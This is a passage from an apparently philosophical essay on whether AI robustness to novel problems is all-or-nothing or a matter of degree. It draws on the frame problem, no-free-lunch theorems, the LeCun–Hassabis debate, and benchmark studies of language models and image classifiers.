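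R2D1 fails because sorting every implication takes about as long as thinking about every implication. This is the computational frame problem of working out an action's consequences without going through everything that is not a consequence. Suppose a robot has 10,000 facts in memory and can check a million items a second. Checking each fact by itself would take a hundredth of a second, but facts often matter in combination, as the position of the bomb and the movement of the wagon do. Checking every pair would take 50 seconds, and every group of three about 46 hours. Adding rules about relevance to a purely deductive system makes the problem worse because, as the AI researcher Marvin Minsky observed, the system still derives all the unwanted conclusions and also derives statements about their irrelevance.

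Most programs of that period used what AI researcher Drew McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy. The program updates the facts that an action directly changes and leaves the rest alone. This is fast, but it can miss indirect effects, and R1 lost its battery in much the same way. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a robot takes a cup from a cupboard and updates the cup's position, but not that of the spoon in it.

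Even with unlimited time, a system would need some way to tell which facts are relevant. Explaining how it could do this is the epistemological frame problem. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, describes it as the difficulty of explaining how "non-magical systems" can be sensitive to relevance that depends on context. Better knowledge of the world is not enough. Dennett imagines that R1D1 has the exact probability of every effect of its action, including 0.7864 that the wheels will make a noise and 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon, but it would still have to find the one probability that matters.

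McCarthy used a river-crossing puzzle to show how many facts could matter. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. One listener suggests walking to a bridge, since nobody said there wasn't one. When McCarthy rules out bridges, the man suggests a helicopter, and then objects to the official solution because the boat might leak. No finite list could rule out everything he might raise, but most people understand at once which possibilities to ignore.

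McDermott and Hayes objected that these wider questions have nothing to do with the original frame problem. Their objection to the name is reasonable, but a system that faces novel problems still has to answer the wider questions.

### The step to all-or-nothing

Jerry Fodor, whose argument from systematicity also supports a difference in kind, gave the most general argument that relevance cannot have fixed limits. He argued that anything could be relevant when we decide what follows from an action, just as it could when scientists decide whether to believe a theory. The decay rate of certain atoms, for example, turned out to bear on the history of human evolution, because it lets us date fossils. Fodor called such thinking "informationally unencapsulated", meaning that it can draw on information from any source. He called the frame problem "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking".

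Fodor's puzzle is how a system could work out that bananas and mandolins, of all things, are relevant. Fast search doesn't solve this puzzle. A search engine can find every web page that mentions both in a fraction of a second, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, somebody has to type in the two words.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, argued that rules for relevance lead to a regress. If a robot takes a cup from the cupboard to make tea, it matters that it can now fill the cup. If it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf under the cup is now exposed. We could write a rule of relevance for each task, but the robot would then have to recognise which situation it was in. To do that, it would need to know which features of the scene were relevant, and these depend on a wider context, which it would also have to recognise.

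We now seem close to concluding that robustness is all-or-nothing. In a closed domain such as chess, a designer can list in advance everything that could matter, such as the positions of the pieces, and leave out the colour of the opponent's shirt. In an open domain such as a household, any fact might matter, so no list written beforehand will be enough. A system that succeeds by using such a list has not solved even a small part of the problem of working out what is relevant in an open domain, because its designer did that work. Adding more closed domains doesn't change this, since the designer has to write a list for each one.

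Dreyfus was almost as critical of robots without such a list. In the 1980s and 1990s the roboticist Rodney Brooks built machines that reacted directly to their surroundings. Some philosophers welcomed them as a step towards the views of Martin Heidegger, who held that people mostly deal with the world through practised skill rather than by consulting a description of it. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus (2007) argued that this kind of AI was still not Heideggerian enough. He argued that Brooks's robots responded only to fixed features of the environment and so avoided the frame problem instead of solving it.

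The argument is strong against programs that rely on lists of anticipated situations. Dennett describes programs that used "scripts", stored outlines of typical situations. They did well when events followed the script or varied in ways the designers had foreseen. When events departed further from the script, the programs behaved like insects repeating a fixed routine, and the designers had to patch them case by case. This fits the all-or-nothing view, which predicts good performance in situations the designers anticipated and a sudden drop outside them.

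It is much less clear that the ability to find what is relevant must be all-or-nothing. Domains vary in how open they are. A warehouse has more surprises than a chessboard and fewer than a family kitchen. Robots could also differ in how often they notice the relevant fact. If one notices it in 60% of unexpected situations and another in 90%, neither always notices what is relevant, but the second will make far fewer mistakes. To rule out such cases, a defender of the argument has to show that whatever lets people find relevant facts cannot exist in a weaker form.

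### People overlook relevant facts too

People are an awkward example for that purpose, because they often miss what is relevant. A novice at chess loses a piece to a move that was in plain view. Dennett mentions people who lock their keys in the car, or who carefully plan how to move a piano and then meet an obstacle they could have foreseen. He suggests that we seldom paint ourselves into corners partly because we remember stories about fools who did, and partly because we check our progress as we go. On this account, some of our robustness comes from noticing mistakes early. Dennett applies the same idea to a robot that makes midnight snacks, which should at least be "surprised" if the mayonnaise turns out to be concrete or somebody has glued the glass to the shelf.

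McDermott and others concluded that a machine needs bounded rationality, not a perfect sense of relevance. Bounded rationality means reasoning as well as limited time and computing power allow. Such reasoning sometimes stops too early, as human reasoning does. Dietrich and Fields (1995) traced the role of the frame problem in Fodor's theory of mind to a commitment to ideal rationality. Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, agreed that their theory does not solve Fodor's version of the problem, but replied that nobody should take that version too seriously.

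Fodor answered that human limitations do not tell us where a machine should stop looking. If a robot may consider only 20 of its 10,000 facts before it acts, somebody still has to decide which 20, and that was the original question.

This answer is right that an explanation is needed. Saying "people use shortcuts" explains no more than saying "the magician only appears to saw the lady in half", Dennett's comparison for philosophers who skip the question of how a trick works. But the all-or-nothing conclusion does not follow. A way of choosing 20 facts can be better or worse, and we can measure how often it includes the one that matters. Sperber and Wilson themselves ask how a mind that cannot know in advance what will prove relevant can at least have non-arbitrary expectations of relevance, and these expectations, too, can be more or less accurate.

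The philosopher Richard Samuels separated the problems in a similar way in *Classical computationalism and the many problems of cognitive relevance*, which defended the theory that reasoning is the rule-governed manipulation of symbols. He argued that some objections from relevance are worrying only if we greatly overestimate what people can do, and that others are hard research questions that every account of thinking has to face. In *Classical Computational Models* (2018), he still counted our ability to pick out relevant information as a genuine concern for that theory, since we cannot survey all our beliefs each time we make a plan. Dennett likewise called the frame problem "everyone's problem". Human brains solve it well enough, so it cannot show that physical systems are incapable of finding what is relevant.

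### What neural networks change

Fodor and Dreyfus mainly had in mind programs that store facts as sentences and reason about them by rules. A neural network instead uses a distributed representation, in which each piece of information depends on many units and each unit contributes to many pieces of information, so it has no list of facts to search. Some researchers hoped that relevant information would simply become active in such a network when it was needed. Haselager and Van Rappard (1998), in *Connectionism, systematicity, and the frame problem*, doubted that distributed representations could hold large amounts of complex, structured information, and that the small networks of the time would scale up. They concluded that the frame problem was no less serious for networks than for classical programs. Their doubt about size now looks mistaken, since language models store an encyclopaedic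 amount of information, but this doesn't settle whether the models use the right information at the right moment.

Language models handle relevance partly through a mechanism called attention. For each word that it processes, the model gives every earlier word a score and converts the scores into shares that add up to 100%. If three earlier words have scores of 3, 1 and 0, their shares are proportional to e³, e¹ and e⁰, which makes them 84%, 11% and 4%. The first word then has by far the most influence on what comes next. (Real models use fragments of words and repeat the process many times in parallel.)

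Attention deals with much of the computational problem, at least for information in the text. A 10,000-word passage has about 50 million pairs of words, which modern chips can process quickly. Our robot would have needed 50 seconds to check that many pairs of facts. Each layer of the network works on the results of the previous one, so three or more facts can also affect one another without the model trying every combination.

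The scores come from training. According to *Words as Difference Makers* (2026), a network starts with small, similar weights, which amounts to assuming that all the words in a text are about equally relevant to the next one. Training then moves the weights for circumstances that make no difference close to zero, and moves others well away from it. The trained model corresponds to a vast number of probabilistic laws that link combinations of words to what is likely to follow.

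This seems to stop Dreyfus's regress. The robot needed a rule to recognise the context before it could apply a rule of relevance. A network needs no separate step, because the same weights respond to the cup, the teapot and the request for tea at once. Training also shapes a network's knowledge and the retrieval of that knowledge together, whereas Dennett's R1D1 stored its knowledge and needed some other means of finding the useful part.

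But what a model learns about relevance depends on the situations in its training data. In an unfamiliar situation, a word that usually matters may be irrelevant, and nobody may have mentioned the decisive fact. Attention has therefore changed the epistemological problem more than it has solved it. The problem used to be about rules, and now it is about how well learned weights carry over to new cases. This is easier to investigate, because we can count how often a model takes the right fact into account, and nothing suggests that the answer must be all or nothing.

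Miracchi (2020), in *Updating the Frame Problem for AI Research*, is more sceptical about computation. Her example is a rule most people follow, that you bring a gift when a colleague invites you to dinner. The invitation may be spoken or written and may use almost any words. In another context, the same words may be a request for advice on how to invite somebody else. The gift could be wine, flowers or a toy for the colleague's child, but a bottle you bought on the way and mean to keep is not a gift. She argues that no formal procedure, defined only by its inputs and outputs, can match such a rule except in tightly controlled surroundings. She expects systems built on formal procedures to be brittle, and in 2020 she noted that deep neural networks did not readily transfer to novel problems.

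The variety of wording is a weaker objection now that language models recognise invitations in almost any form. Miracchi's deeper claim is that intelligent agents respond to meaning itself while computers respond only to symbols, and test scores alone could hardly settle that. She restates the frame problem as the question of how computation, a body and an environment can together produce a system that makes use of relevance, and she expects gradual progress, starting with simple robots that move on legs. So someone can think that minds differ in kind from computations and still expect machines to approach human abilities by degrees.

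### Oka's test

Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, turned the frame problem into a prompt and gave it to 13 language models, one of which was a compressed version of another. In the prompt, the model acts as a city guide and is given ten facts, including a broken-down car, an apartment building that could collapse at any moment, delayed trains, free ice cream at a shopping mall and mimosa in bloom. A visitor wants to go to the library, and the model has to say which facts affect the route and which it can ignore. It must then revise the route because the path near the café has closed and the visitor also wants to take a train to a museum.

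Each model answered the same prompt five times. ChatGPT-4o graded the answers on six criteria worth ten points each, such as selection of relevant information and clarity of explanation. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6 out of 60, ChatGPT-4o itself 47.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. The nine small open models averaged between 0 and 28. Most models scored higher on a separate task about the meaning of an invented word. Oka concluded that some of the larger models were beginning to give substantial answers to both problems.

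The main weakness of Oka's test, as a measure of the frame problem, is that Oka had already reduced the whole city to ten facts. The models therefore had to sort a closed set, which is the part of the problem that Fodor and Dreyfus thought a designer could solve in advance. The scores also depend on abilities other than judging relevance. The 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 averaged 5.4, and the same model with extra training in following instructions averaged 27.8. This training may have taught the model to answer the question at all, rather than to identify what was relevant.

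Phi 3 and three other models gave the same answer word for word in all five trials, so their five trials count as only one. For the other models, similar scores across the five trials show consistency on this prompt but don't show how the models would handle other cities or errands. The grader was also one of the models being tested, and no human checked its marks. It gave 28 points to Phi 3 and 19 to the compressed version, a gap that Oka thinks may come from small differences in wording and tone. Oka acknowledges that the grading needs to be checked against human judges and that one scenario cannot measure general intelligence.

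### A fact that nobody mentions

A question that spread on social media in February 2026 comes closer to the original difficulty because it leaves out the fact that matters. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. They have to drive, because the car needs to be there. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, report a test in which only five of 53 models answered correctly every time. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) attributes the mistake to salience bias, meaning that models focus on the prominent, explicit distance and overlook the unstated requirement. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) calls the question a clean modern example of the frame problem.

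Results on the same question also vary widely with the prompt. In *Prompt Architecture*, instructions to reason in a structured way raised a model's success from 0% to 85%. A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), gave such instructions to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and got 100 correct answers out of 100. With the instructions placed inside two longer prompts of the kind companies use in their products, the model was right 0 times out of 20 with one and 6 times out of 20 with the other. Of those six answers, only two mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash. Testing with only one of these prompts could have led to the conclusion that the model always sees the relevant fact or that it never does.

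Li and colleagues noticed that a correct answer doesn't show why a model gave it. A model may answer "drive" because it has taken account of the car, or because driving is usually the safe recommendation. In the second case, it would still answer "drive" if the person were only going to the car wash to buy a gift card. So they wrote 100 pairs of everyday scenarios that differ by a word or two, with a hidden constraint that applies in only one of each pair. For example, one scenario is about moving a couch, and the other is about moving a lamp, which a person can carry. A model's selectivity is the share of cases in which it acts on the constraint when it applies, minus the share in which it does so when it doesn't. A model that always gives the cautious answer gets 100% − 100% = 0, although it would have a perfect score on an ordinary test.

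They gave the pairs to ten models in the versions available in July 2026. These are four of the ten, with the human raters for comparison:

| | Acts on the constraint when it applies | Acts on it when it does not apply | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
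| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

On this measure, sensitivity to an unstated fact is a matter of degree, and people are not perfect either. The comparison somewhat overstates how well people do, because Li and colleagues kept only scenarios on which most of the raters had agreed. The models acted on the constraint 73% of the time when an object had to be at the destination, as in the car-wash question, and at least 92% of the time for other kinds of constraint.

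Another experiment suggests that models weigh the need for the car against the distance rather than treating it as decisive. Li and colleagues varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and recorded how strongly seven open models leaned towards walking. The preference for walking fell smoothly with distance, just as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, and the need for the car lowered it by a roughly constant amount. A model that treated the car as decisive should favour driving at every distance. Suppose, for example, that a model favours walking to a nearby coffee shop by 5 points on a logarithmic scale of odds. If the need for the car subtracts 3, the remaining 2 points still mean odds of about 7 to 1 for walking. At a greater distance, where the preference for walking is only 1 point, subtracting 3 gives about 7 to 1 for driving. Six of the seven models switched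 in this way, at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh correctly favoured driving throughout, but only because it never had a strong preference for walking.

For these models, the need to bring the car was one consideration among others, when it should have settled the question. Someone who defends a difference in kind could reasonably cite this, because a reason that rules out an option works differently from one that only counts against it, even if both produce scores that vary by degree. However, Li and colleagues did not run the distance experiment on people, and they describe how the models' answers change but not the mechanism inside the models.

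Telling a model to look for relevant facts helped little. Li and colleagues tried three such instructions on four models, and only one of the twelve combinations clearly improved selectivity, by 0.04. When asked to list the conditions necessary for reaching the goal, GPT-5.4 acted on real constraints no more often, but acted on absent ones about 5 percentage points more often. A fourth instruction, to imagine that the most prominent thing in the scenario was unavailable, made DeepSeek R1 act on absent constraints 31 points more often. Dennett's designers also began by instructing their robot to consider more implications. A similar weakness may appear when a model forms a false theory of an unfamiliar game. *ProRAC* (2025), which uses language models to follow a situation through a series of actions, found familiar errors about what an action leaves unchanged, its indirect effects and the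 conditions it requires.

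## The case for a difference of degree

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin argued that the minds of humans and other animals differ in degree, not in kind. He pointed out that the gap in mental power between a lamprey and an ape is wider than the gap between an ape and a person, yet a long series of intermediate animals fills that wider gap. If small steps lead from the lamprey to the ape, more small steps could lead from the ape to humans.

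Gradual descent does not rule out a difference in kind, because small changes can have sudden effects, as when cooling water freezes. Machines also share no ancestors with animals. At most, Darwin's argument makes it plausible that a mind can be partly robust to novel problems.

*The limits of machine intelligence* (Shevlin, Vold and colleagues, 2019) extends the comparison to machines. It defines general intelligence as the ability to use the same core set of mental resources on many different tasks. On this definition, a person is more intelligent than the Go program AlphaGo because they can do more kinds of things, not because they calculate faster. The paper also describes flexible intelligence in many animals, citing the communication of bees, the navigation of migratory birds, and the memory and tool use of crows and their relatives.

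Shevlin and colleagues also allow that some differences may be differences in kind. Many animals learn by association. Fewer, including bees, lizards and dogs, learn by watching their own species, and perhaps only humans and birds use causal reasoning to solve a task. Causal reasoning may well differ in kind from association, but that difference would not separate humans from all other animals. Shevlin and colleagues suggest giving each animal or machine an "intelligence profile" with several dimensions.

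Whether machines can become flexible by small steps depends partly on an old dispute in psychology over whether all mental operations consist of associating ideas. David Hume thought they did, and some researchers still hold a version of this view. If they are right, bigger networks and more computing power might be nearly enough to make machines flexible. Shevlin and colleagues thought in 2019 that researchers would probably settle the matter in the following decade. Language models have since gained much of their breadth from this kind of scaling. This supports the view that flexibility is a matter of degree, but it does not prove that more scaling will close the remaining gaps.

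### No learner is good at everything

The no-free-lunch theorems give a more general reason to doubt that any system simply has robustness. David Wolpert and others proved these theorems, which concern how well learning methods perform across all possible problems, in the 1990s. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) explains them with the example of a learner that has to classify bowls of oatmeal as tasty or not.

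Suppose bowls differ only in temperature and colour, so there are four kinds. A "world" is a complete list of which kinds are tasty, and with two possible answers for each kind there are 2^4 = 16 worlds. We have tried three kinds and liked them all, which leaves two worlds:

| Kind of bowl | Our experience | World 1 | World 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hot, bright | Tasty | Tasty | Tasty |
| Hot, dull | Tasty | Tasty | Tasty |
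| Cold, bright | Tasty | Tasty | Tasty |
| Cold, dull | Not tried | Tasty | Not tasty |

If we guess that the fourth kind is tasty, we are right in World 1 and wrong in World 2, and the opposite guess reverses this. Either guess is right in exactly half of the worlds that fit our experience.

The same holds whatever the first three bowls taste like. The 16 worlds form 8 pairs, and the two worlds in each pair differ only in the fourth bowl. A learner has the same evidence in both, so it makes the same guess and is right in one of them. Every learner is therefore right in 8 of the 16 worlds, whether it expects patterns to continue, expects them to break, or always answers "tasty".

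Counted this way, every learner is equally robust, so robustness is neither all-or-nothing nor a matter of degree. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) describes another version of the theorem that does not depend on counting worlds. In this version, for every learner there is some task on which it will probably do badly, although another learner would do perfectly.

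No learner, human or machine, can cope with every possible novel problem, so calling a system robust means little unless we say for which range of problems. The all-or-nothing view therefore has to be about some narrower range, and a system might cover more or less of that range.

### Why the actual world is different

The equal scores depend on treating all 16 worlds as equally likely. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, because it makes the bowls we have tried irrelevant to the one we have not tried. We have no good reason to assume that about the world we live in.

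In six of the 16 worlds, a simple rule holds: every bowl is tasty, no bowl is tasty, only temperature matters, or only colour matters. A learner that always chooses the simplest rule that fits its experience will classify the fourth bowl correctly in all six. Since it must be right in eight of the 16 worlds, it is right in only two of the other ten. If p is the probability that we live in one of the simple worlds, and the worlds within each group are equally likely, the learner's chance of success is p + 0.2(1 − p). When all 16 worlds are equally likely, p is 37.5% and the learner succeeds half the time. If p is 60%, it succeeds 68% of the time, and if p is 90%, it succeeds 92% of the time. A learner that always makes the opposite guess succeeds 50%, 32% and 8% of the time in these three cases. Once some worlds are more likely than others, learners differ in robustness, and they can differ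 by any amount.

Real data do seem to be simple. Goldblum and colleagues measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. At most one random string of bits in 512 has a program even ten bits shorter than the string itself, but the real datasets that they examined were much more compressible. They also took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, rearranged the numbers into images, and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks fitted the correct labels better than random labels, although the images looked nothing like photographs. Even untrained language models assigned higher probability to simple number sequences than to complicated ones.

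Goldblum and colleagues conclude that one flexible learner with a preference for simplicity can handle many kinds of problem, and add that a few general types of network have already replaced many specialised programs. This is good evidence that a learner's range can be wide. But their learners got training data for each new problem. Goldblum and colleagues also distinguish a learner that cannot learn a problem from a trained model that fails on out-of-distribution examples. A network that can learn to predict flight delays from flight data may be useless at that task if it was trained only on photographs.

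*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) defends an even more general learner, which assumes that the world has some structure, but no particular type. The method, developed by the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, favours short programs that fit the data. However, no computer can find the shortest program in every case, so real learners have to use approximations.

Many standard learning algorithms also rely on people for part of the work. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that these algorithms take two inputs, the data and a model, meaning a set of rules to choose from. We can justify such an algorithm by showing that it does as well as possible with any model it receives. But if a person has to supply a new model for each unfamiliar problem, some of the robustness comes from that person.

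### Every finite system fails somewhere

Real systems have limited memory, time and energy, so each must fail at some level of difficulty. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), Yann LeCun gives the example of the General Problem Solver, a 1950s program whose creators thought it could solve any problem if it could search through possible answers and recognise a correct one. They did not realise that most interesting problems, such as finding a travelling salesman's shortest round trip, have far too many possible answers to search.

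Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about energy in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. If a system divides a fixed amount of energy among more and more tasks, the share for each task approaches zero, so they expect specialists to outperform generalists. But this treats the tasks as separate, whereas one procedure, such as column addition, can cover infinitely many sums. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure, but note that it can hurt when they conflict. Limited energy therefore does not rule out a broad method, although it restricts how long a system can apply that method to any one problem.

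Limits on search also help explain why unfamiliar problems are harder. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and only one sequence of steps works. Experience with similar problems lets a system ignore most of the options at each step, so the less familiar the problem, the more options remain. If the system tries the remaining sequences in random order without repeating any, its chances are:

| Options left at each step | Possible sequences | Success with 1 million tries | Success with 10 million tries |
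| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 59,049 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 1,048,576 | 95% | 100% |
| 5 | 9,765,625 | 10% | 100% |
| 6 | 60,466,176 | 2% | 17% |

The system uses the same method, and only its familiarity with the problem changes. Yet with a million tries, adding one option at each step lowers its success from 95% to 10%. A difference of degree can therefore produce a sharp drop. In this example, ten times as much computing moves the drop by about one row.

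This is compatible with a difference in kind. Fodor and Pylyshyn expected limited memory to cause mistakes even in a mind with a fully general method, and Deutsch accepts that some problems take too long to solve. Both sides can agree that every success curve eventually falls, while disagreeing about where and how steeply.

### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025, LeCun and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, argued publicly about whether people have general intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes both. On a podcast, LeCun said that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" and that people only seem general to themselves. His example was chess, which people play worse than computers because they cannot remember enough possible lines of play. In LeCun and Manyika, he adds that a $30 gadget can beat people at chess.

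Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He conceded that any finite system must specialise to some extent in what it learns. But he described human brains and large AI models as approximate Turing machines, or general-purpose computers, which could in theory learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. That is close to Deutsch's view. As for chess, Hassabis found it amazing that people had invented the game at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

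Goldfeder and colleagues responded in February 2026. They took universal intelligence to mean acting intelligently in every computable environment, and general intelligence, as Hassabis used the term, to mean the ability to adapt to any computable task with enough resources. They argued that people have neither. Even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, its limited memory, time and attention mean it can handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems". In their view, we feel general because we cannot see our own blind spots.

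Every finite system can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible functions, so the size of that fraction cannot distinguish a flexible system from a rigid one. With ten yes/no features, for example, there are 1,024 possible inputs and 2^1,024 ways to label them, a number with 309 digits. A learner that could master every rule with a description of up to 100 bits might know about 2.5 × 10^30 rules, which is still almost none of the total. A thermostat also covers almost none of it, despite being far less flexible.

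LeCun and Hassabis agree that finite systems have to specialise and that people can learn a great deal. Much of their dispute arises because Hassabis is talking about what a brain could learn with unlimited resources, while LeCun is talking about what it can do with the resources it has. Their examples do not settle how robust people are to novel problems. Chess is difficult for Magnus Carlsen, but it is familiar to him. Inventing an airliner involves novel problems, but it took many people and generations of earlier work, so it shows little about what one brain can do.

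They also seem to differ about what will work in engineering. Goldfeder and colleagues want specialised systems that learn quickly, and doubt that one AI could match the specialists at both folding proteins and folding laundry. One of their main examples is AlphaFold, a program from Hassabis's company that predicts the shapes of proteins. Hassabis puts more emphasis on what natural problems have in common. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said natural systems have structure because evolutionary processes shaped them. He has also conjectured that a learning algorithm on an ordinary computer can efficiently discover any pattern found in nature. If he is right, the no-free-lunch theorems matter much less in practice, though a specialist program may still do better on a particular pattern.

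LeCun argues for differences of degree, but like Armstrong, he also thinks that language models lack something important. A pure language model, he says, produces text without searching for a solution or predicting what its actions would do, while people use a mental model of the world to plan in situations they have never faced. He says language models can seem very clever until a question falls outside their training, when they suddenly look "totally stupid", and he thinks several conceptual breakthroughs are still needed.

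### Degrees with a threshold

Robustness could also grow steadily but have very large effects once it passes a certain point. Suppose a project contains 20 unfamiliar problems and fails if any one goes unsolved. A system with an independent 90% chance of solving each problem completes about 12% of such projects. At 95% it completes about 36%, and at 99% about 82%. A company might find the first system useless and the last one valuable, although their success rates on single problems differ by only nine percentage points. Goldfeder and colleagues note that market competition eliminates organisations that do not perform well enough, which can turn a small difference in ability into a large difference in outcome.

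A sharper threshold appears if solving one problem helps to solve others. Suppose each solution leads, on average, to r further solutions. If r is below 1, the expected total number of solutions, including the first, is 1/(1 − r). That is 2 when r is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. Once r reaches 1, the expected total has no limit, as in a nuclear chain reaction, even though the underlying ability has grown only slightly.

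Human culture may have crossed a threshold of this kind. Shevlin and colleagues observe that even pen and paper transformed what people could do, by extending their memory and letting them do complicated arithmetic. A species that was slightly better at preserving and passing on its solutions could end up far ahead of its relatives. This would reconcile Darwin's small steps with the wide gap that Penn and colleagues describe. These calculations show only that such a threshold is possible. To look for one in AI systems, researchers would need to measure success on both single problems and whole projects. If success on single problems rises smoothly while the number of completed projects jumps, the jump can be explained without a new kind of ability.

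### A degree needs a scale

One objection is that calling robustness a matter of degree is not very informative without a scale. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a definition nobody can measure is hardly a definition. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, acknowledged that they would have to solve several practical problems before they could base a test on their definition. The oatmeal example has the same difficulty, since the learners had equal scores until we decided that some worlds were more likely than others.

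Goldfeder and colleagues propose a scale based on how quickly a system learns useful new tasks. They leave open what counts as useful and consider the choice largely irrelevant to their argument, but it can change the ranking. Suppose system A learns a new game in one hour and a new language in 100, while system B takes ten hours for each. B has the lower average, 10 hours against 50.5. If we compare ratios instead, A is ten times faster at games and ten times slower at languages, so they tie. Someone who cares mainly about games would choose A. Differences in experience also complicate the comparison, because A may have played many similar games before.

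Comparisons between animals have a related problem. An elephant can pick up a tool with its trunk, but a fish has to use its mouth. An animal may also understand a task but fail it because it cannot control an impulse. Shevlin and colleagues helped set up the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition that gives AI agents tasks from animal research in a simulated world. The agents can explore a playground beforehand but cannot practise the tasks. They all face the same unfamiliar problems, but someone still has to decide how much each problem counts.

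Talk of degrees still makes sense despite the objection, because some comparisons need no numerical scale. People could tell that one day was hotter than another long before they had thermometers. Likewise, if one system solves every problem that another solves and some others too, it is more robust on those problems however we weight them.

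## Whether success fails gradually or suddenly

Researchers have looked for sudden failure by giving systems less familiar or more difficult problems, and for sudden success by making systems larger or training them for longer. They have found both sudden and gradual changes, sometimes in the same set of answers. A sudden drop in performance could result from the loss of an ability, but also from a strict grading rule, an odd choice of test questions or a build-up of small mistakes.

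### Unfamiliar photographs

The most extensive experiments on unfamiliar inputs used image classifiers and are now several years old. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, under 213 conditions. One test used ImageNetV2, a newer set of photographs collected by closely following the original procedure. People do about equally well on both sets, but all 78 standard classifiers did worse on the new one. Their scores on the old photographs predicted their scores on the new ones almost perfectly.

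A good classifier tends to do well on any photographs, so a high score on new ones does not show special robustness. Taori and colleagues therefore defined effective robustness as a model's accuracy on the new photographs minus the accuracy expected from an ordinary model with the same score on the old ones. In one of their examples, model A drops from 80% to 75% and model B from 90% to 76%. Suppose ordinary models drop from 80% to 68% and from 90% to 80%. Then A has an effective robustness of 7 points and B of −4, although B is more accurate on both sets. Most techniques for making classifiers robust did not improve effective robustness on natural photographs. The main exception was training on larger and more varied collections, which added one or two points in several cases.

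Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, extended this work to more than 3,000 models. They plotted each model's accuracy on the new test set against its accuracy on the old one, using a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. For most pairs of test sets, the models fell close to a straight line. If a new test set lowers every model's score by half a unit, for example, a model with 84% falls to 69% and one with 97.7% falls to 93%. For small photographs in ten categories, the line usually accounted for 99% of the variation between models. Larger networks, longer training and more data moved a model along the line but rarely off it.

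Classifiers did not suddenly become robust at any level of ordinary accuracy, which is evidence against an important threshold, at least for this sort of novelty. The results are much less informative about differences in method, since nearest-neighbour programs, which label a picture by finding the most similar stored examples, fell on the same line as deep networks.

The pattern has exceptions. Miller and colleagues also trained networks to find tumours in images of tissue from several hospitals. Among networks with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95%. Networks that are equally accurate on familiar data can therefore differ greatly in robustness, as we would expect if some had learned to recognise tumours and others had relied on how a hospital stains its slides. *LCA-on-the-Line* (2024) describes separate lines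 relating accuracy on old data to accuracy on new data, one for models trained on images alone and another for models that also learn from text. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that the relationship can reverse. When many training labels were wrong and an irrelevant feature, such as the colour of a digit, was linked to the label, models that did better on the old data did worse on the new.

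More recent models also lose accuracy gradually. *OODBench* (2026) tests models that handle both images and text on familiar street scenes, unusual ones and a harder set of unusual ones. Random guessing would score 50%. One model scored 97%, 88% and 87% respectively, and another scored 67% on the hardest set.

One sharp bend in the older data came from the choice of test images. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a particular classifier, ResNet-50, had got wrong. Taori and colleagues found that models weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, while scores rose steeply among stronger models. Selecting images this way would produce a bend near ResNet-50's level even if ability improved gradually, so the bend is not evidence of a threshold of ability.

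### New combinations of known parts

In all these tests the categories stayed the same. A more demanding kind of novelty requires a system to recombine things it has learned, an ability Fodor and Pylyshyn thought networks would lack.

In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained neural networks to turn commands into actions, so that "walk twice" became WALK WALK. When they trained a network on a random 80% of the commands, it got 99.8% of the others right. When the training commands needed at most 22 actions and the test commands needed 24 or more, the best result was about 21%. They also taught networks a command only by itself and then tested it in combinations. The networks got about 1% right for "jump" but about 90% for "turn left", probably because other training commands had included left turns. The two tests are equally novel to a person, but a small difference in training data determined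 whether the networks seemed to have the ability.

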